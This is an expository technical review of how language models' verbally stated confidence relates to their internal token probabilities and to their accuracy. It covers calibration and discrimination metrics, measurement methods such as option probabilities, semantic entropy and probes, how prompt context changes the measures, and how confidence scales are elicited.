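# How language models' stated confidence relates to their internal probability of being correct

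## Internal probability, stated confidence and accuracy

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a letter or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around it then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Two things can indicate how sure the model is of an answer: the probability it computes internally for that answer, and a statement in its output such as "I am 90% sure". The model generates that statement token by token, like any other sentence.

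Nothing in this design forces a model's stated confidence to match its token probability. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, token probability is the only confidence signal that exists by construction, whereas a verbal statement has to be elicited. Many deployed systems hide their token probabilities, which leaves users with the verbal statement when they decide whether to trust an answer. How stated confidence depends on token probability is a question for both computer science and psychology, since psychologists have collected confidence ratings from people since the early days of their field.

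### One question, two numbers

*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito et al., 2024) illustrates the procedure with a question about which element is common in the atmosphere. The options are A. Oxygen, B. Nitrogen, C. Gold, D. Iron and E. Helium. Oxygen is also common in the atmosphere, but suppose the answer key has B. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter.

The raw score of a token is its logit, z. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

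P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Say, with invented figures, that B receives 0.72, A 0.16, E 0.015, D 0.003 and C 0.002. These add up to 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is spread over tokens that are not option letters, such as the "The" of a full sentence. The model writes B. To get a probability among the five options, Kumar and colleagues divide the chosen option's share by the total for all options, after taking the larger value where "B" and "b" both occur. Here that gives 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. This is the internal probability, p: the probability that the chosen answer is correct, as estimated in this case from token probabilities.

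The model then adds that it is 90% sure, so its stated confidence is c = 0.90. The internal probability, p, and c can both come from a single reply. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), in which models sorted images of bowel tissue into nine classes, took the written integer and the probability of the label's first token from the same response, so differences in the images could not explain any difference between the two measures. In any setup, p, c and the judgement of whether the answer is correct must all refer to the same answer to the same question. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, call this the alignment rule. Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own answer breaks the rule.

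Probabilities are awkward to compare near the ends of their scale, so much of the modelling uses log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), also called the logit of p. Log odds are zero at p = 0.5, 1.39 at 0.80 and 2.20 at 0.90. A step from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log odds, while a step from 0.98 to 0.99, which halves the chance of error, adds 0.70. With only two options, the log odds of the chosen answer equal the answer-logit difference, which is the raw score of that answer minus the raw score of its rival. With five options, the two measures differ. B's raw score exceeds A's by ln(0.72 / 0.16) = 1.50, slightly more than the log odds of 1.39 given above, because the log odds also count the small probabilities on C, D and E.

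The softmax gives p, the probability that the model will write "B". To know whether p is also the probability that "B" is correct, we have to measure whether answers written with probability 0.80 are right 80% of the time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, therefore treat such values as one accessible signal among others, not as the true uncertainty. The same caution applies to c. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) starts from the usual definition of confidence, an estimate of the probability that a chosen answer is correct, and questions whether a model's verbal reports are such estimates.

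### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties connect a confidence score with accuracy, and both apply to p as well as to c. Calibration is agreement between a confidence level and the share of answers that are correct at that level. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the example of a person or a model that reports 75% on many questions: calibration is best when 75% of those answers are right. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights equal to the bins' shares:

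ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or halving every score leaves it unchanged.

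A confidence score can be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, or vice versa. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a quiz-taker who gets 60% of her answers right and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her scores separate right from wrong completely (AUROC = 1), but her average confidence is 86% and her ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. A model that is right on 75% of questions and reports 75% every time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors.

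### Three comparisons

Internal probability (p), stated confidence (c) and accuracy can be compared in three pairs, which researchers often conflate. Comparing p with accuracy tests whether the token probabilities are good forecasts. Comparing c with accuracy tests whether users should trust the model's stated confidence. Comparing c with p tests whether stated confidence tracks internal probability, which can be checked even on questions whose answers nobody knows.

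Some authors call the agreement of c with p "faithful calibration". Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, warn that this differs from calibration in the traditional sense, which concerns accuracy, and that the two can diverge when a model's internal uncertainty does not match its accuracy. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) makes the same distinction. From here on, "calibration" refers only to agreement with accuracy.

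Comparing c with p involves more than one question. If c always exceeds p by 0.1, the two are perfectly correlated but their values still differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure association (whether c and p rise and fall together) separately from agreement in magnitude (whether their values are close), and distinguish both from calibration.

Good results for p and for c against accuracy do not establish how c relates to p. Both can predict the same outcomes well without tracking each other, as an invented example of 100 questions in four groups of 25 shows.

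| Internal probability (p) | Stated confidence (c) | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 25 | 25 |

The model correctly answers 10 + 20 = 30 of the 50 questions with p = 0.6, which is 60%, and 20 + 25 = 45 of the 50 with p = 0.9, which is 90%. So p is perfectly calibrated. The table is symmetric in p and c, so c is perfectly calibrated too. They also discriminate equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.70. But at each value of p, half the questions have c = 0.6 and half have c = 0.9, so p and c are independent and their correlation is zero.

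In a second model, stated confidence always equals internal probability. The model answers 50 questions at (0.6, 0.6), getting 30 right, and 50 at (0.9, 0.9), getting 45 right. Every measure that compares either p or c with accuracy gives the same result as for the first model, but the correlation between p and c is now 1. The correlation can also be negative. A third model answers 15 questions at (0.6, 0.6) with none right, 35 at each of (0.6, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.6) with 30 right in each group, and 15 at (0.9, 0.9) with all right. Both scores are still perfectly calibrated, but their correlation is −0.4. The correlation can vary this much because calibration fixes the share correct at each value of p and at each value of c, but not how often each value of p occurs with each value of c.

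In the independent case, every answer is right when p and c are both 0.9, although neither score alone indicates more than 90% accuracy. Ranking the questions by p + c raises the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80. If c only restated p, it could not improve the ranking, so here c must contain other information about the answer. A weak correlation between c and p therefore does not by itself show that the stated confidence is worthless.

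Kumar and colleagues give examples of all four pairings of high or low internal probability (p) with high or low stated confidence (c), taken from GPT-4's answers to a common-sense test. GPT-4 chose a laboratory as the place to find white mice (p = 1.00, c = 1.00). It chose school as the place where one met one's best friend since kindergarten (p = 0.99, c = 0.20) and teeth as the place where a cavity would be a worry (p = 0.69, c = 1.00). Its answer to a question about what satisfies curiosity had p = 0.69 and c = 0.40. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common each pairing is.

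Studies of models' internal activations suggest that stated confidence is partly separate from the internal probability of being correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes, which are simple regressions on a model's internal activations, predicted both the accuracy and the stated confidence of Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, but along nearly perpendicular directions (cosine similarity below 0.04). This suggests that the two are independent but doesn't prove it, because readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated across questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted stated confidence well beyond what a calibrated token probability could account for, and that the converse also held.

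### What psychophysics adds

Correlations describe how c varies with p, but not the steps between them. To describe those steps, researchers have turned to psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive and report. In *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, Guggenmos (2022) applied his model to a typical psychophysics experiment, in which twenty people each completed 2,800 trials. On each trial, participants saw a striped patch on a noisy background, decided whether it was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from vertical, and rated their confidence on a continuous scale. The task had several levels of difficulty, and participants chose correctly 77.7% of the time.

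The standard account of a trial has a hidden middle. Let x be the stimulus, positive for clockwise and negative for counterclockwise, larger in size when the task is easier. The observer does not have access to x, only to

y = x + perceptual noise

The quantity y is the decision value. Its sign determines the choice, and its size indicates how strong the choice is. Perceptual noise is the random variation in y when the same stimulus is shown again. Suppose an observer sees x = 1 three times, and noise makes y equal to 1.4, then 0.3, then −0.2. The observer correctly answers "clockwise" the first two times, with high and then low confidence, and wrongly answers "counterclockwise" the third time, also with low confidence. The distance of y from zero indicates how likely the choice is to be right, so an ideal confidence rating should depend on it, according to *History biases reveal novel dissociations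 between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*.

People's ratings are less orderly than that. Metacognitive noise is random variation that affects the confidence report but not the choice. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* places this noise after the choice has been read out and before confidence is computed. Guggenmos also allows for noise at the moment of reporting, such as when someone misplaces the cursor on the rating scale. In *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025) model the rating as a separate quantity that has its own noise and can include information about the stimulus that the choice did not use. Such an observer resembles the model in the four-group case, whose stated confidence carried information that p lacked.

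The experimenter sees the stimulus, the choice and the rating, but not the decision value y, and so needs a model of the hidden steps to infer the noise in them. The perceptual noise can be estimated from how quickly accuracy rises as the tilt grows. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, for example, a stimulus of x = 1 should produce about 84% correct choices. Perceptual noise also scatters the ratings, because they are based on the decision values. Only the scatter beyond this amount counts as metacognitive noise, so Guggenmos fits his model first to the choices and then to the ratings.

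When a language model chooses between two answers, the difference between their logits plays much the same role as y. Its sign determines the answer if the software picks the more probable token, and its size gives the log odds. Experimenters can often read this difference directly, whereas psychologists have to infer y. If a provider withholds the logits, experimenters can still use measures such as meta-d', the sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings. The models borrowed from psychology still need changes, because a language model computes the same values each time it receives the same input and so has no perceptual noise.

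To study how a language model's internal probability of being correct (p) relates to its stated confidence (c), an experimenter first measures p on a set of questions and elicits c for the same answers. The experimenter then plots c against p before choosing a formula, since the plot will show whether c takes more than two or three distinct values. The next step is to choose a mathematical model of how p becomes c, fit its parameters and compare it with rival models on the same data. Finally, the experimenter checks the fit by simulating answers from known parameter values and testing whether fitting the model to them recovers those values.

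## Measuring the internal probability

Researchers estimate a language model's internal probability (p) that its answer is correct in several ways, since no single number inside the model is p. These methods need different kinds of access to the model and measure different things.

| Measure | Formula | Access needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | P(chosen option) / Σ P(all options) | Probabilities of the option letters | Preference among the listed options |
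| Length-normalised likelihood | exp((1/n) Σ ln P(token)) | Probability of each answer token | Preference for one exact wording |
| P(True) | P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")) | Token probabilities for a follow-up question | The model's verdict on a proposed answer |
| Sample agreement | Matching samples / all samples | Repeated answers | How often the model gives the same answer |
| Semantic entropy | −Σ P(meaning) ln P(meaning) | Repeated answers, preferably with their probabilities | Spread of the answers over different meanings |
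| Linear probe | 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) | Internal activations, h, and labelled examples | Whatever the labels record |

### Option probabilities and output consistency

In the question about the atmosphere, the option letters had a total probability of 0.90 and B had 0.72, which gave p = 0.80. Because p is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the total was. If B had 0.072 and the other letters 0.018, p would still be 0.80, even though the model would probably write something other than a letter. Recording the total alongside p is therefore useful. Variants such as "B" and "b" matter less because Kumar and colleagues found them in under 3% of cases.

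The prompt also needs to list the options. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) found that the largest model it tested, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests when the prompt listed lettered options. The researchers would not expect calibrated answers without such a list, because a model can divide its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Each option's probability also depends on the other options listed. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse.

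Option probabilities can also show how concentrated the model's answers are. With M options,

output consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

H is the entropy, a measure of spread. Output consistency is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all options have equal shares. In the atmosphere example, the five shares are 0.80, 0.178, 0.017, 0.003 and 0.002, so H = 0.586 and output consistency is 1 − 0.586 / 1.609 = 0.64. If the other four options had 0.05 each, p would still be 0.80 but output consistency would fall to 0.52. The formula does not take the correct answer into account, so a model that always chose oxygen would have an output consistency of 1 even though it was always wrong.

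*CaliDist* (2026) normalises the entropy differently, dividing H by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers in the sample rather than the number of options on offer. If ten samples split nine to one between two of five options, one minus the normalised entropy is 0.80 when H is divided by log 5 and 0.53 when it is divided by log 2. If all ten samples agree, *CaliDist*'s formula divides zero by zero.

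### Free-text answers

The probability of a free-text answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Length normalisation instead uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the exponential of their mean log-probability. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, the product is 0.098 and the geometric mean is 0.46. The arithmetic mean, which *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) uses as one of its confidence scores, is 0.69, and the probability of the first token alone is 0.99. The term "the token probability" could refer to any of these if a report doesn't specify further.

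All four depend on the wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to measure uncertainty about meaning instead. To compute it, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy of the totals. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, which a second language model can judge. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the answers' meaning.

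Automatic grouping makes mistakes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a human's. An LLM judge, a smaller entailment model and an embedding method scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on several indices of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match.

Semantic entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it doesn't give a probability for the answer the model chose. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts it with a function that equals 1 at zero entropy and falls smoothly towards 0 as entropy rises. A more direct estimate of p is the total probability of all answers with the same meaning as the chosen one. Without token probabilities, one can use the sample agreement, which is the share of samples with that meaning.

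Estimating the probability by counting sampled answers adds sampling error. If the true share is 0.80, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 0.13, and one from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.04. When all ten samples agree, the estimated share is 1 and its log odds are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of samples that agree and the number that don't, which changes the estimate from 10 / 10 to 10.5 / 11, or about 0.95.

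Suppose a model answers "Thomas Jefferson" when asked for the third president of the United States. In this invented case, the two tokens of the name have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.97. Over all possible replies, the probabilities are:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | 0.35 |
| Jefferson | 0.30 |
| It was Thomas Jefferson | 0.15 |
| James Monroe | 0.12 |
| John Adams | 0.08 |

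The length-normalised likelihood is √(0.36 × 0.97) = 0.59. Adding the probabilities of phrasings with the same meaning gives 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.80. If the model states a confidence of 0.80, it appears overconfident by 0.21 on the first measure but matches the second exactly. The likelihood is lower because the model's probability was divided among several phrasings of an answer it strongly favoured.

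Grouping answers by meaning solves the wording problem, but it cannot reveal a confident mistake. A model that has learnt a false date will repeat it in every sample, so its semantic entropy will be low. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy captures only the uncertainty in a given model's outputs, and leaves out the uncertainty about whether the model's parameters are the right ones.

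### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues also asked models to judge their own answers. They put the question and a proposed answer in a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability the model assigned to each letter. This measure, P(True), works for any answer that fits in a prompt, including a computer program.

With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

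P(True) is closer to stated confidence (c) than the other measures are, because it also comes from asking the model about its answer. A high correlation between c and P(True) might show only that the model responds similarly to two similar requests, so it is weaker evidence that c reflects the probabilities with which the model chose its answer.

### Probes on activations

A linear probe multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the model's answer is correct. The experimenter fits the weights on questions with known outcomes and leaves the model unchanged. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.

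What a probe measures depends on its training labels. If the labels record whether the model's answers were correct, the probe's output estimates the model's internal probability of being correct. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes on semantic entropy instead, so their output estimates how much the model's answers vary in meaning. Even a probe trained on correctness labels may pick up the consistency of the answers more than their accuracy.

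Probes may also fail on new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to their models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The target for each training question was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. They retrained the whole model along with the new output, which allowed more freedom than a linear probe. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on Lambada, a test of completing passages. Training on other tasks, including Lambada, raised the Lambada AUROC to 0.853. P(IK) also refers to the question, not to a particular answer, so comparing it with confidence in one answer violates the alignment rule.

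### From preference to probability of correctness

Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce each string. They depend on the text the model learned from and on its later training, and they can be higher or lower than the chance that an answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example question "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picked whole numbers from this range at random would give each a probability of 0.01 and have an output consistency of zero, yet about three quarters of its answers would be correct.

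To treat a score as a probability of correctness, one has to compare it with outcomes on questions whose answers are known. If the scores are too high or too low, temperature scaling can often correct them. It divides every logit by a constant, T, before the softmax:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The experimenter chooses the T that gives the known correct answers the highest total log-probability on one set of questions, then tests it on held-out questions. This T only corrects the scores and need not equal the temperature used to generate text.

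Suppose a model answers 200 two-option questions, 100 with p = 0.90 and 100 with p = 0.99. It gets 75 right in the first group and 91 in the second. With two options, temperature scaling divides the log odds by T. The best T here is about 2, which turns 0.90 into 0.75 and 0.99 into 0.91.

| Held-out questions | p before scaling | p after scaling | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
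| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

With one bin for each value of p, the ECE on the held-out questions falls from 0.12 to 0.02. Scaling preserves the order of two-option questions by p, so the AUROC and the rank correlation between c and p stay the same. The gap between c and p does change, which can lead to different conclusions about it, so a study should report p both before and after scaling.

Kadavath and colleagues applied this correction to models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. These models appeared very poorly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that a single temperature can't fix.

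A free-text answer has no fixed list of alternatives for a softmax to normalize over. Experimenters can instead convert the answer's score to a probability of being correct by fitting a logistic regression (Platt scaling) or an isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases. Both methods still need data on whether answers were correct for the same kind of question and prompt.

### How the measurement changes the result

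A token's probability depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. Kim and Kang measured how much this affects comparisons with stated confidence. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, which gave 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 questions each. One prompt asked the model for a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the guess, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed while placing the guess after different texts. For each text, they computed the guess's token score, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

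In the bare context, the prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". In the "Answer:" slot, that word was at the start of the model's reply instead of in the user's message. In the "Guess:" slot, the prompt was the original request, and the model's reply began with "Guess:", where it had originally written its answer.

| Score | Mean | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.913 when right, 0.813 when wrong | 0.433 | 0.702 |
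| Token score, bare context | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" slot | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, "Guess:" slot | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The three ECEs for token scores are nearly equal, even though the scores erred in opposite directions. The mean token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context, but above accuracy in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. The AUROC also rose in all 20, so the context changed the ranking of the answers as well as the level of the scores.

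These changes were about as large as the differences such studies try to measure. In the bare context, stated confidence and the token score differed by an average of 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. Moving to the "Guess:" slot shifted those gaps by 0.287 and 0.189. On each metric, which of the two did better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases with a clear winner in both contexts. Steyvers and Peters conclude from their review that token-based measures usually separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. In these experiments, that held on average in the "Guess:" slot but not in the bare context.

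Most of the change came from the instruction. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, the AUROC was 0.549 when the prompt contained only the question and 0.722 when it also asked for only a short guess. This is probably because a chat model given a bare question would often begin a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability however sure the model is. Also asking for a probability barely changed the AUROC in the "Guess:" slot (0.759 without the request, 0.757 with it), but it raised the mean token score from 0.663 to 0.732.

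The measured probability also depends on which string is scored. When Kim and Kang scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, the mean probability in the "Guess:" slot fell from 0.732 to 0.273, but the AUROC rose to 0.783. The reference answer averaged 0.460 when the model's answer was right and 0.105 when it was wrong. Scoring the reference answer can't be used to measure confidence, however, because it requires the answer key. The model's own answer to a different prompt also scored 0.187 lower in the "Guess:" slot than the answer it wrote there.

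Other choices had smaller or less regular effects. Replacing the geometric mean with the first token's probability moved the ECE gap by 0.054 in the bare context and 0.060 in the "Guess:" slot. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer moved it by 0.181 and 0.005, respectively, excluding one dataset where almost no answers matched exactly. Using a different method to compute the calibration error moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

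Results were steadier on multiple-choice questions, where the models saw lettered options. The AUROC gap shifted by only 0.043 on average, and which score had the higher AUROC never changed. The ECE shift was at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but it reached 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset. Lettered options are therefore a safer basis for modelling how c depends on p, but they still require a fixed prompt.

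Recalibration did not make the contexts interchangeable. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regressions in one context and applied them in the other. When each context had its own regression, the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was 0.196 for the bare context and 0.170 for the "Guess:" slot. Swapping the regressions raised these scores by 0.124 and 0.149.

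Stated confidence also depended on how the answer was worded. The researchers put a chosen answer after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, the dataset's standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative form listed. A correct answer received only 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Researchers therefore need to record the exact answer string when measuring stated confidence (c) as well as internal probability (p).

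The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters, and smaller in models without instruction training. The experiments covered short English answers without prior reasoning, so they don't show how large the effect is for long answers or reasoning models. Published studies differ on whether the context asks for confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 earlier comparisons. Of the 11 methods with a stated context, five asked for confidence and six did not.

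For a model's confidence in its own answer, they recommend reading the token score in the prompt that produced the answer. That score also suits a comparison of stated confidence (c) with internal probability (p). In their data, mean stated confidence exceeds the mean token score by roughly 0.7 in the bare context but by little more than 0.1 in the "Guess:" slot. The same replies would therefore suggest extreme overstatement if p were read in the bare context, but only mild overstatement if it were read in the "Guess:" slot.

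### Closed models

Many of these measures are unavailable for OpenAI's newest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities or custom temperatures. The restriction has applied when models use reasoning, the hidden text that a model generates before it answers. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

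Older models give more access to token probabilities. OpenAI's model list still includes GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and a user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano accepts requests for the 20 most probable tokens at each position. If an option falls outside the top 20, only an upper limit on its probability is known, so the sum over all options may be incomplete.

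Outside researchers can still sample answers from GPT-6 Astra repeatedly, at whatever temperature OpenAI has set. They can also approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting how often the model replies "true". To compare c directly with token probabilities, they have to use open models or older closed ones, such as the GPT-4 version that Kumar and colleagues tested. Applying the results of those comparisons to current reasoning models means assuming that they hold across model generations and ways of answering.

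Access to log-probabilities would not remove this difference. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the probability of the final answer depends on that text. This probability can be close to 1 even if another attempt would reach a different answer. Repeated sampling averages over these attempts, so sample agreement can differ widely from the probability of the final answer in a single attempt at the same question.

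## Eliciting the stated confidence

The experimenter chooses the form, timing and scale of a language model's confidence report, as well as the decoding method. These choices limit the values that stated confidence (c) can take, and therefore which statistical models one can fit to the data.

### Format, timing and decoding

| Format | Example | Resulting data |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Confidence: 85" | Numbers, mostly a few round ones near the top |
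| Category | One of ten classes, or "keep" against "withdraw" | Ordered classes with unknown distances between them |
| Phrase | "It was probably Jefferson" | Words that still need a value, and many answers with no hedge at all |

If the model states its confidence (c) before answering, c can refer only to the question, since there is no answer yet. The number also becomes part of the text before the answer, so an internal probability (p) read at the answer depends on c. Placing the confidence after the answer avoids both problems. Asking for it in a separate follow-up question also lets the experimenter hold the answer fixed and ask about it in several ways.

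A model can express conflicting levels of confidence in the same answer when asked in different ways. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. For 37% of its correct answers, DeepSeek-R1 chose both to withdraw the answer and to bet on it. If a study had used only one of these questions, its conclusion about the model's confidence would have depended on which one it used.

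Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeating a question normally produces the same stated confidence. Sampling tokens instead shows how much the stated confidence varies between requests. To measure this variation for a single answer, one fixes the answer and samples only the confidence, because sampling both would mix reports about different answers.

### How the scale shapes the report

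Most studies ask for a number from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested whether that range matters. It gave six models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, 1,319 maths problems from GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. For every range, the prompt asked for an answer and then an integer, and labelled the lowest number "no confidence at all" and the highest "absolute certainty". The study used greedy decoding.

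On the 0–100 scale, three values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's reports.

| Model | Most common report | Accuracy at that report | Share of top three values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
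| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

Sampling at a temperature of 1 only slightly reduced GPT-5.2's tendency to report confidence in multiples of five. On MMLU, the share of such reports fell from 94.2% under greedy decoding to 88.1%.

Dai and Wang then changed the range, adding Llama 3 8B as a seventh model. Their main measure was metacognitive efficiency, or M-ratio, which divides meta-d' by the sensitivity of the answers. Averaged over the seven models, it was 0.70 on a 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. Every model did better on 0–20 than on 0–100. The average ECE over the six main models also fell, from 0.13 to 0.10.

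Other ranges made the reports worse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept reporting values near the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio dropped from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of reports fell clearly outside the range. At least 58% of reports were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 permitted integers are.

Other researchers have found the same clustering with other models and tasks, so it is well established. The advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain. Dai and Wang rescaled the reports to 0–1 and counted those above 0.9, or alternatively above 0.95, as high confidence, rather than using the standard fit for meta-d'. A cut at 0.95 admits five values on the 0–100 scale (96 to 100) but only one on the 0–20 scale, and on the 0–5 scale both cuts admit only the top value. Part of the difference between scales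 may therefore come from where the cut falls. Some of the published figures also disagree. GPT-5.2's top three values cover 83.2%, 85.8% and 81.5% of reports on the three tests, an average of 83.5%, but the published average is 85.3%. A gain as small as GPT-5.2's, from 0.92 to 0.95, needs replication with a measure that has no cut, such as AUROC.

If the stated confidence c takes only three values, it is closer to a set of categories than to a continuous measurement. A smooth curve fitted to such data can look precise even though it depends on the average position of a few clusters. The fitting method then has to treat a stated 95 as a rounded value.

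### Recovering a graded report from the digits

A written number hides how close the model came to writing a different one. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, recover this information by averaging over the probabilities of the digit tokens:

ĉ = Σ_d 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d · P(units digit = d)

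where d runs from 0 to 9. Dividing ĉ by 100 puts it on the same scale as p.

Suppose a model writes "95" as its confidence on two questions. On the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.98 and 8 with probability 0.02, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The probability-weighted average is 88.2 + 1.6 + 4.5 = 94.3. On the second, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The average is 63 + 24 + 4 = 91.0, which is 3.3 points lower even though the model wrote the same number.

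The formula is approximate because it treats the two digits as independent. The software gives probabilities for the units digit after the 9 the model wrote, but not after an 8. If 5 and 0 were equally likely to follow an 8 in the second question, the exact average would be 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 82.5 = 90.55. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this error because the tens digit contributes most of the total.

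A reply of "100" doesn't fit the two-digit formula and needs its own term. This matters because 100 was the most common report from two of Dai and Wang's models. Some models store a number such as 95 as a single token. For these models, one multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results.

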